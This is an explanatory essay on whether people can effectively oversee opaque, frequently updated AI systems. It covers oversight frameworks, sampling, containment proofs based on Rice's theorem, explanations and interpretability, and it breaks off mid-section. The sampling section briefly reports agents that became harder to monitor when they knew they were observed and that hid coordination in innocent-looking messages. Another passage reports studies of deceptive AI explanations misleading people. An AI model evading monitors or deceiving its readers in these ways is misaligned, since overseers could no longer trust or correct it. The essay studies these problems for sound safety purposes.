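# Is effective human oversight of AI possible when systems are opaque and change often?

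## What does human oversight of an AI system require?

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. The overseer may be the system's user or someone else. Lawmakers rely on the idea a good deal. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems in use. The reasoning is that some risk remains after testing and engineering, and a person overseeing the system in use can catch part of it. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their report on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describe oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation, one that depends heavily on the other safeguards.

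A hospital might use an AI tool to flag possible bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Such bleeding needs fast treatment, and *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* describes emergency departments where growing numbers of scans lengthen reporting times, more often at night and when staff are few. For each scan, the tool estimates the probability of haemorrhage, marks the suspect region and can move the scan up the radiologist's list. A radiologist then reads the images and writes the report. A clinical safety officer tracks how often the tool raises an alarm, how often radiologists overrule it and whether either number is changing, rather than reading individual scans.

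Tools of this kind make mistakes. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran 2,919 head scans through one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. It misread 592 of them, typically scans with a faint bleed or something that resembles blood on CT, such as a calcification or a tumour. Overseers are hardly needed for obvious bleeds, but to catch most of these errors they have to look closely at the scan.

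### A working definition

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out the framework that was the Dagstuhl seminar's main product. They define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates they should. The framework's authors measure effectiveness by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms".

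"Deliberate" oversight does not depend on luck. A nurse who happens to spot a wrong flag helps the patient, but oversight in this sense requires a designated person with training and a place in the organisation. "Sufficiently" implies that some harm will still get through.

Gaube and colleagues divide the work into at least three layers, and they apply the division to the CT tool. In real-time oversight, the reporting radiologist compares the tool's output with the images, the patient's history and earlier scans, and can ignore, correct or override it before harm occurs. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look across many cases at alarm rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports. They can order retraining, restrict the tool's use or suspend it. Compliance oversight belongs to compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators, who enforce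 legal and contractual duties and can withdraw the tool's certification. (The framework's short definition has compliance overseers working in real time. In the CT example they work through periodic audits and incident notices, which seems the more realistic picture.)

The division makes sense because people in each layer miss something. A radiologist who overrides the tool twice in one night can't tell whether the model is failing or just made a couple of chance errors. With enough cases, the safety officer can tell, but too late for the patients concerned. Splitting the work also risks diffusing responsibility, as Gaube and colleagues found when they tried their framework on a hiring system with two formally designated overseers.

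The framework also sets out three aims for the overseer, in order of increasing difficulty. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, the radiologist reads a scan unaided if it never reaches the AI server or if the image is blurred because the patient moved. The second, error detection, is harder because the tool may give no sign of trouble, so the radiologist has to notice the missed bleed and decide to override the tool. The most ambitious aim is synergy, in which the radiologist and tool together do better than either would alone. This requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tool's correct outputs as well as rejecting its wrong ones. Under this aim, the overseer's own corrections count as a possible source of harm. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag makes a false override, which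 replaces a right output with a wrong one and leaves the patient worse off.

### Approving, monitoring and deciding on use

People in different positions may count as providing oversight. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI name three approaches. Roughly, human-in-the-loop means that a person approves each decision, human-on-the-loop means that a person monitors the system and can stop it, and human-in-command means that a person decides whether the organisation uses the system.

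Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the real difference between approving and monitoring is causal, and that the loop metaphor obscures it. An output that needs approval has no effect until the approver acts, whereas a monitored output takes effect unless the monitor blocks or changes it. The two arrangements can look almost identical on paper. An influential scale of automation places a computer that acts if the human approves just one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. But if the human is inattentive, the first computer doesn't act and the second does.

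The radiologist may well be both a gate and a switch. If every report needs the radiologist's signature before it leaves the department, the radiologist is a gate for the report. But if the tool reorders the worklist by itself, the radiologist is at most a switch for the order, and may not notice that a scan has dropped towards the bottom because the tool missed a bleed.

Under Baum and Laux's definition, an overseer must be prepared and positioned to monitor consciously and to reduce risk substantially, so someone who approves every case without judging it isn't an overseer. They also hold that oversight is corrective by nature, so approving is never in itself overseeing. That may be stricter than practice needs. Gaube and colleagues count the reporting radiologist as a real-time overseer, letting one person be both operator and overseer. Baum and Laux permit this too, but they treat it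 as a design problem because someone who has to keep a process running loses some critical distance from it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer, and building the system so that it shows where the operator's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

The people who decide how the tool is used act on a longer timescale. In the CT example, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend it. Decisions made in advance matter most when nobody could react in the moment. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for a human to correct. A person can still adjust the thresholds that trigger it, then revise them after reviewing how it behaved.

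### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A person can hold any of these positions and still be ineffective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer can be present and lack any of the four. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, documents cases of this.

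Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

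Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the aim of oversight, so a radiologist who can't explain an AI tool's calculations may still have epistemic access. Police officers and judges in the Basque Country received scores from a tool that estimates the risk of severe partner violence. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and in some instances followed them uncritically.

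An overseer has self-control if they can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion and boredom undermine this. On Sterz and colleagues' account, oversight of a fleet of self-driving cars is ineffective if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, however willing that person is. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS recounts that US crash investigators also criticised Uber's system design for doing too little to keep her watching the road.

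To have fitting intentions, an overseer must want to mitigate the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Ill will would violate this condition, but an ordinary conflict of duties can too. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. Another example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set targets for volume. The EDPS judged that staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but that their incentives discouraged them from doing so.

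Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

One weakness of the account is its heavy reliance on the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues keep it vague on purpose, since a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different kinds of control. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but don't say how much is enough. Another weakness is that their conditions describe the overseer's situation, whereas Gaube and colleagues look at results. A rested, well-trained and conscientious radiologist with full authority will still sometimes miss a faint bleed. It seems safest to treat the four conditions as things an overseer can't reliably do without, and to measure whether overseers who meet them prevent much harm.

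### Opacity, change and automation bias

Opacity is a person's inability to tell how or why a system produced an output, and it limits their epistemic access to the system. Fang and colleagues describe all FDA-cleared radiology models in clinical use as black boxes, which means hospitals can't inspect the models' internal components or intermediate results.

A model update is a deliberate change to a system in use, such as retraining, a new version, or new instructions or tools. Updates also reduce epistemic access by making old knowledge out of date. Over months, a radiologist may learn that the tool tends to mistake calcifications for blood. After an update, the tool may no longer do this, and it may have a new weakness that nobody in the department has encountered yet.

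Drift is a change in a system's performance caused by changes in the world or its inputs, not by a deliberate update. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in the patient population, scanners, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as causes of drift in radiology AI. Drift also reduces epistemic access, and the radiologist will have difficulty noticing it because the screen may look no different. Monitoring trends across many cases is the safety officer's job, but a hospital may have nobody doing it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable monitoring framework, so models may stay in use while their performance declines unnoticed.

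Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what the automation misses, instead of checking for oneself. Sterz and colleagues link it to three of their conditions. An overseer who stops looking for contrary evidence loses epistemic access. If nothing bad happens for a while, carelessness can become a habit, which they interpret as either a loss of self-control or a sign that the overseer's intentions no longer fit the job. They also note that the bias starts as reasonable behaviour, because it is rational to focus on something else when a system is nearly always right.

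None of these problems directly removes causal power. A hospital could give its radiologists every override they might want, and they could still not know when to use one. A stop button is probably the easiest part of oversight to require and inspect, but it does little to help overseers know when to intervene.

### Complete and effective oversight

Complete oversight would require a person to understand and check every consequential output or action of a system. For the CT tool, a radiologist would have to read every scan in full, flagged or not, and know why the tool scored it as it did. Oversight is effective if it measurably lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, even if no one checks everything.

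If the hospital stopped asking radiologists to read scans that the tool had marked clear, its oversight would be incomplete. But radiologists could still read a random sample of those scans, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests for X-rays that an AI has labelled normal, and the hospital could suspend the tool if misses increased. Whether that was good enough would depend on how many bleeds got through, how quickly the sample revealed them, and how many the radiologists had been missing before. A rule that someone must sign every report looks like complete oversight but may achieve very little, as happened with the Robodebt reviews. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of control" in such cases.

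Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) ask in the title of an editorial, *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* The answer depends on whether one means complete or effective oversight. A single consequential output that nobody understood or checked refutes a claim of complete oversight. A claim of effective oversight needs a comparison, and the Dagstuhl participants who worked on evaluation proposed comparing the system's performance with and without oversight. For the CT tool, that would mean counting missed bleeds, delayed treatments and unnecessary interventions in both cases.

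## Is it impossible to oversee everything a system does?

Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller wrote *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* while editing a special issue of *New Biotechnology* on AI in the life sciences. They argue that AI systems are becoming so complex, opaque and autonomous that people find it hard to use them responsibly, and that large neural networks and generative AI undermine human understanding and decision-making. They conclude only that complete oversight "may" no longer be viable "in certain contexts", so a department where radiologists still read every scan does not contradict this.

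The rest of the conclusion is more hopeful. Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller think that human-AI collaboration and trustworthy design can preserve accountability and safety. They consider explainable AI, human-in-the-loop systems and regulation as ways to do this, but grant that these have limits. Holzinger has long worked on explanation. The Austrian Science Fund's scilog profile of him, *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, describes his concept of "causability", the measurable extent to which an explanation helps a human expert understand in a specific context of use. Better explanations might help a person understand more of what a system does, but they don't obviously let anyone check more outputs. They may slow each check, since the reviewer also has to read the explanation.

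### Volume, speed, comprehension and change

The claim that nobody can oversee everything rests on at least four premises, and each can hold without the others.

One premise is that the system produces more consequential outputs than the available people can check. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that AI can make errors at a scale and speed beyond human capacity. But an organisation can hire more reviewers or automate fewer decisions, so volume is mostly a matter of cost. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. It says that testing their behaviour thoroughly costs so much more than testing single answers that most organisations can't afford reliable coverage.

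Whether a system acts too fast for a person to check it sometimes depends on how it was designed. Training cannot make a driver react faster than automatic emergency braking, but a bank could hold an automated payment for an hour so that someone can look at it. A developer can also make an agent pause before every step, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) seems to go too far in calling it "impossible by construction" for a person to approve each action of an agent on a long task. With so many pauses, though, the user would lose much of the benefit of delegating, and the approvals might not be very useful. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews get worse when requests for approval are very frequent or come under time pressure.

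A person can keep only so much detail in mind, but how much they need to understand a system depends on how developers build it and what tools exist for inspecting it. With current methods, nobody can follow a large neural network the way anyone can follow a decision tree with six branches, though better methods might change that.

The premise about change is that what people learn about a system goes out of date. The limits here are mostly current engineering practice and the cost of retesting. A hospital could refuse updates and keep one version of its CT tool for years, but its patients and scanners would still change, so some drift would remain however much it spent.

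In many places, these premises make complete oversight impractical, or possible only if the organisation gives up what it bought the system for. None of them makes it impossible everywhere, but the editorial's hedged claim doesn't require that. Large teams of agents worsen the problems of volume and speed at the same time, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of concern.

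### The argument that it is impossible in principle

Some writers go further and argue that overseeing everything a system does is mathematically impossible, whatever the budget. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) both rely on a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953.

Rice's theorem is about what programs do rather than how their code is written. Having fewer than 100 lines is a property of a program's code, and a computer can check it easily. Never printing a patient's name is a property of its behaviour. A behavioural property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can correctly decide whether every possible program has it. Safety, under any sensible definition, is such a property.

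The theorem follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which asks whether a program will stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect predictor of halting. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor would be wrong about that program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the predictor to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. An author can make the catalogue wrong by reading the entry and doing the opposite.

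*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning, in a five-step proof, to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human.

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
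3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can reveal this for every T and I. So Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would let the machine act only when its actions are harmless. This requires computing Harm, so they conclude that total containment is impossible.

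Alfonseca and colleagues draw a milder practical lesson than their title suggests. Engineers often handle unsolvable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and the paper says that the best containment could achieve is an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". An overseer who only has to reduce harm could be very happy with that. But Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the practical safety people enjoy with ordinary software would carry over to a superintelligence.

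### What the proofs leave open

Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can work on every program. But engineers usually want to know about the particular program in front of them, as *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who considers powerful AI uncontainable, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

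Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, so they assume that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. They therefore disagree about what a superintelligence would have to be like, which computability theory can't settle.

Applying Rice's theorem to AI already in use raises a similar problem, because a program can be easy to judge even if its language can express any computation. *The Two Boundaries* holds that virtually every deployed AI system meets the theorem's conditions because developers write agents in such languages, including Python. But a particular Python program may be only two lines long. The argument is stronger when an agent writes and runs new code as it works, since its overseers then face programs that nobody chose in advance.

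Restricting the design also helps. Melo and colleagues suggest starting from components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, so every resulting system has the property too. They also note that an ordinary feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input and so always halts. In principle, one could run such a network on every possible input and inspect every answer.

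Checking a single output doesn't require predicting the system's future behaviour. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that tests each output as it appears and substitutes a harmless default if the output fails. The hard part is writing a test that captures what people want. A radiologist who compares a flag with the scan does the same kind of check by eye. It may be difficult to tell whether a faint grey patch is blood, but not because of the halting problem.

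*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a checker can and can't do. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run programs that an AI has written. If the rule is never to perform some forbidden action, watching the programs run will eventually expose every violation, but no amount of watching can clear every safe program, because the next step could always be the forbidden one. Existing gatekeepers attempt less. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe and rejects some harmless ones. A runtime monitor blocks the forbidden action when a program attempts it, without predicting whether it will. Human oversight, understood as monitoring and intervening, is more like a runtime monitor than a procedure that certifies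 programs in advance.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the obstacle arises. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all of the unsafe ones. Other programs were each written to defeat a particular checker by consulting it and then doing the opposite of what it predicted. Every checker that took less than the full time allowed was wrong every time about the program written to defeat it. Random programs aren't deployed AI agents, so the 1.6% can't be applied to real systems, but the contrast suggests that the theorems matter most where something is working against the checker.

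A check that is possible in principle can still take too much computation to carry out. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ (more than 10²⁴⁰) possible greyscale images of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, so nobody will test a network on all of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites proofs that verifying even simple properties of common kinds of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every case. For some simplified transformers, the design behind language models, verification in the worst case needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. So for any particular system the obstacle is again the time and memory required, which are sometimes more than anyone could ever supply.

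### How much one reviewer can catch

In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and 10 of them are wrong. One reviewer checks n random cases and detects a share d(n) = 0.9 − 0.0008n of the errors among them, which falls as n grows because the reviewer's attention is limited. On average, the reviewer sees n/100 errors and catches (n/100) × d(n). A triage tool that picks out suspicious cases might instead flag 200 cases that contain 8 of the 10 errors.

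| Cases checked | Errors among them | Share detected | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 500 at random | 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 200 at random | 2 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 200 flagged by the triage tool | 8 | 0.74 | 5.9 |

With these numbers, checking everything is the worst of the four policies. Random checking does best at around 560 cases, but even then it catches only about 2.5 errors. Even if the triage tool put only 4 of the 10 errors among its 200 flagged cases, the reviewer would catch about 3, which is more than random checking catches at its best. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, and the table shows how much the allocation can matter.

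All of this assumes that the reviewer's detection rate falls as they check more cases. If the reviewer detected 90% of errors however many cases they checked, reading all 1,000 would catch 9 errors, more than any other policy. Full review catches more errors than reviewing only the 200 flagged cases as long as the reviewer detects more than about 59% of the errors across all 1,000.

The line also assumes that a heavier load makes the reviewer worse on every case, which could happen if they have to rush. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer has about 29 seconds per case with 1,000 cases and nearly two and a half minutes with 200. Tiredness alone wouldn't make the total fall, because a tired reviewer might catch nothing in the last 400 cases but wouldn't lose what they had caught earlier.

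Computer scientists have modelled something close to this in "learning to defer", where an AI system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most of this work treats the person's accuracy as constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a method that accounts for how many cases the person has already handled. In its simulations, the person's accuracy rises to a peak, then declines along an S-shaped curve to a floor. On one set of everyday images, accuracy starts at 70 to 90% and can fall towards 40 or 50% within a session of 200 images. FALCON was generally more accurate than the earlier methods it was tested against, whatever share of cases went to the person.

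These results support the general idea that workload should affect which cases a person sees, but not the particular line in the example. The curve has a floor, and it describes how often a person classifies an image correctly, not how often they notice someone else's mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FALCON did well with simulated people who followed unfamiliar versions of the type of curve it was trained on, but a real reviewer may not follow any version of it.

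*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that estimates a person's current reliability from their recent right and wrong answers, without assuming that reliability follows a particular pattern over time. It can therefore also detect a recovery after lunch. Here too the experts were simulated, but for one task their accuracy followed curves copied from real people labelling images, some of whom got markedly worse within a session. However, the system can learn whether the person was right only on cases it passed to them, and only if somebody later verifies the answer.

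### Oversight as sampling

Defenders of oversight can reply that it never meant checking everything. Financial auditors don't redo a year's bookkeeping, and a factory that tests the strength of its products by breaking them can't test them all. They examine a sample, estimate how common errors are, and investigate if the rate is too high. The EU AI Act is compatible with this approach. *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to "duly monitor" a high-risk system, "as appropriate and proportionate", which doesn't seem to mean checking each output.

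Sampling reduces harm mainly by showing people when to repair or suspend the system. If the reviewer in the example checks 50 random cases a day, they catch an error only about every other day. Over a month, though, they check 1,500 cases and catch about 13 errors, enough to notice if the error rate doubles. A hospital that never acts on the results gains almost nothing from sampling.

Finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer checks 300 random cases and finds no errors, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, that still allows about 10 errors a day, the same number as in the example. The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 66% of errors, as in the example for 300 cases, the bound rises to about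 1.5%.

Auditors can often check an entry against an invoice or a bank statement, but someone reviewing AI output may have no comparable record. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that did coding work. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on scaling human oversight to large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research.

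*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, accepts oversight as a necessary safeguard but argues that the current conception rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgment, access to knowledge and institutional responsibilities. It warns that oversight may remain an illusion of control unless someone spells out the conditions for making it meaningful. The paper recommends moving from reactive approval to control built into an organisation's structure, through clear norms, stress tests that take account of incentives, and a systematic accounting of what overseers can't do. Ben Green has made a related criticism of policies that rely on oversight of government algorithms.

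Sampling needs clear norms, because two reviewers who disagree about what counts as an error can't estimate an error rate. An organisation can also measure the limits of its overseers. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI agents before businesses deploy them, treats the reviewer's success rate as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. A hospital could mix scans with known bleeds into the radiologist's list and count how many the radiologist finds. It would then have its own figures instead of invented ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the human agreed with the machine, to see whether anyone is rubber-stamping.

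### Where sampling fails

A sample will usually miss a rare error. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, the system in the example makes one every ten days. A daily sample of 50 cases has a 5% chance of including each one, so on average the first to appear in a sample would be the twentieth, after about 200 days.

If the severe errors occur in a recognisable type of case, reviewers can check every case of that type, as auditors may examine every very large transaction. *Agent-Native Applications* describes how this could work for agents. Developers list the actions that always need review, the agent can ask for help when uncertain, and the software coordinating the agents can call in a person if it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. This works only if someone can tell that a case is high-stakes before knowing whether the output is wrong. If the CT tool misses a bleed, for example,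 reviewers cannot tell from the worklist that the scan differs from the others marked clear.

Reviewing a sample of finished work cannot undo an irreversible error, though it may prevent the next one. If an agent consults a person only after taking an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". People need to approve such actions beforehand, and if there are too many to judge carefully, the organisation has to allow fewer of them or limit the damage each can do.

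Deliberately hidden errors are harder to catch because they can evade the method used to select cases for review. The triage tool in the example catches so much because the errors have features that it flags. If a system produced errors without those features, all 10 could end up among the other 800 cases, which the reviewer doesn't read. Adding a random 50 of those 800 to the reviewer's daily load is a precaution with little downside. While the tool is working, the reviewer would catch about 0.2 fewer errors a day because of the extra load, and would find an unflagged error about every eleven days. If the tool failed completely, the reviewer would start finding one every two or three days.

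Random selection protects against errors outside the flagged cases, provided that nobody can predict which cases the reviewer will check. It doesn't protect against wrong outputs that look right to the reviewer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites studies in which monitoring became less reliable when agents could tell they were being observed, and in which agents hid their coordination in innocent-looking messages. Checking more of the same outputs won't help much with this problem. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, such as a later scan or the patient's outcome, and somebody has to pay to collect it.

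## Can people oversee a system whose workings they cannot understand?

An overseer can check the process that led to an output or check the output itself, and opacity mainly hinders checking the process. Gaube and colleagues suggest that explainability may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, which would make large neural networks hard to oversee, but people often judge an answer without knowing how it was produced. For example, anyone can check a long division by multiplying back. Sampling a system's outputs helps only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong one.

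### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, traced opacity to three sources. Companies and governments keep systems secret, most people lack the training to read them, and machine learning models are too large and too unlike human reasoning for anyone to follow.

All three can affect the same hospital. The vendor of a CT tool doesn't let the hospital inspect the tool's neural network. Even if it did, the radiologist couldn't read the code. The vendor's own engineers can inspect everything, but they couldn't explain in ordinary terms why one scan scored 0.83 and another 0.41.

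Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and partial disclosure is sometimes enough. Someone who sends a question to a hosted language model can't normally tell which model answered, so a provider could substitute a cheaper one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Each reply then comes with a proof that the committed model generated it. For a request of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the proof takes about 17 seconds to check, but producing it takes roughly 72 times the usual amount of computing per processor. An evaluator could use such a proof to confirm that the public gets the model they tested, but it wouldn't help them understand the reply.

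Training at least partly fixes a lack of expertise. The Basque police officers and judges who followed risk scores they couldn't interpret lacked expertise, and a course could teach them what a score means, how often it is wrong and in which cases. They still wouldn't know why a particular person got a particular score, but they might not need to.

Neither expertise nor full access does much about complexity. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, the model that FlashProve's developers used for their tests, but even a specialist can't read off the reason for an answer from its 400 billion parameters. To understand such a model, people have to rely on software-generated explanations, research into the model's internals, or the reasoning that the model writes out.

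### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five preregistered experiments on hiring decisions, in which 1,403 students and human resources employees received a mix of correct and incorrect advice. In three of the experiments, some participants also saw a heatmap or chart explaining the AI's advice. Incorrect advice consistently made people's decisions worse, and the explanations did little to help them dismiss it.

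Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found a case where explanations do help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. An explanation that highlighted the proposed path reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones. Making the explanation harder to check increased overreliance, and paying people more for correct answers reduced it. They conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation helps when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task.

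This could account for the hiring result. A person can trace a highlighted path and see whether it runs into a wall. A heatmap over an application shows which parts affected the advice, but someone still has to judge the applicant. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) makes the general point that explanations rarely help people and AI together outperform both working alone, because they rarely let a person verify the answer.

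The CT tool falls somewhere in between. When it flags a bleed, it marks a region, and the radiologist can look there first. But it marks nothing on a scan it clears, so the radiologist has to read the whole scan to confirm the result. The explanation is therefore least useful for missed bleeds, which are probably the errors the hospital most wants to catch.

A language model's explanation of its answer is usually more text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Supporting details made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

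A convincing explanation can be poor evidence that an answer is right, because the system may be able to produce an equally convincing one for a wrong answer. Suppose a hypothetical AI adviser is right 80% of the time, and readers find its explanations convincing for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a reader's confidence in an answer from 80% to only about 81%. If only 5% of the wrong answers had convincing explanations, the reader's confidence should rise to about 99%. When the question is which exit of a maze can be reached, showing an open path is strong evidence for an answer, because no such path leads to a wrong exit.

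In practice, readers may be moved much more than one percentage point. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with news headlines, in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*. Their 589 participants rated whether headlines were true, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. A false verdict with an explanation shifted beliefs more than a false verdict alone, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Participants did find logically invalid explanations less credible, which suggests they can catch a bad argument on the page more easily than a false premise. (Automation bias can mislead people even without an explanation.)

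### Reading a model's internals

A better explanation would come from the computation itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's parts do and how they combine. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes the hope that overseers could one day monitor a running model with something like a near-perfect brain scan and switch off its tendency to deceive.

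The obvious part to start with is the neuron, a small unit that produces a number from its inputs. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the standard example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using neurons in combination.

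Starting in 2023, researchers trained other networks to untangle these combinations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a combination that supposedly meant "God" might respond to text with no logical connection to religion. It also reports that the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical work such as lie detection.

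In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too early, and that a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting pointed shapes. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, the estimate is about 90%, with another 7% or so having two related jobs, when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

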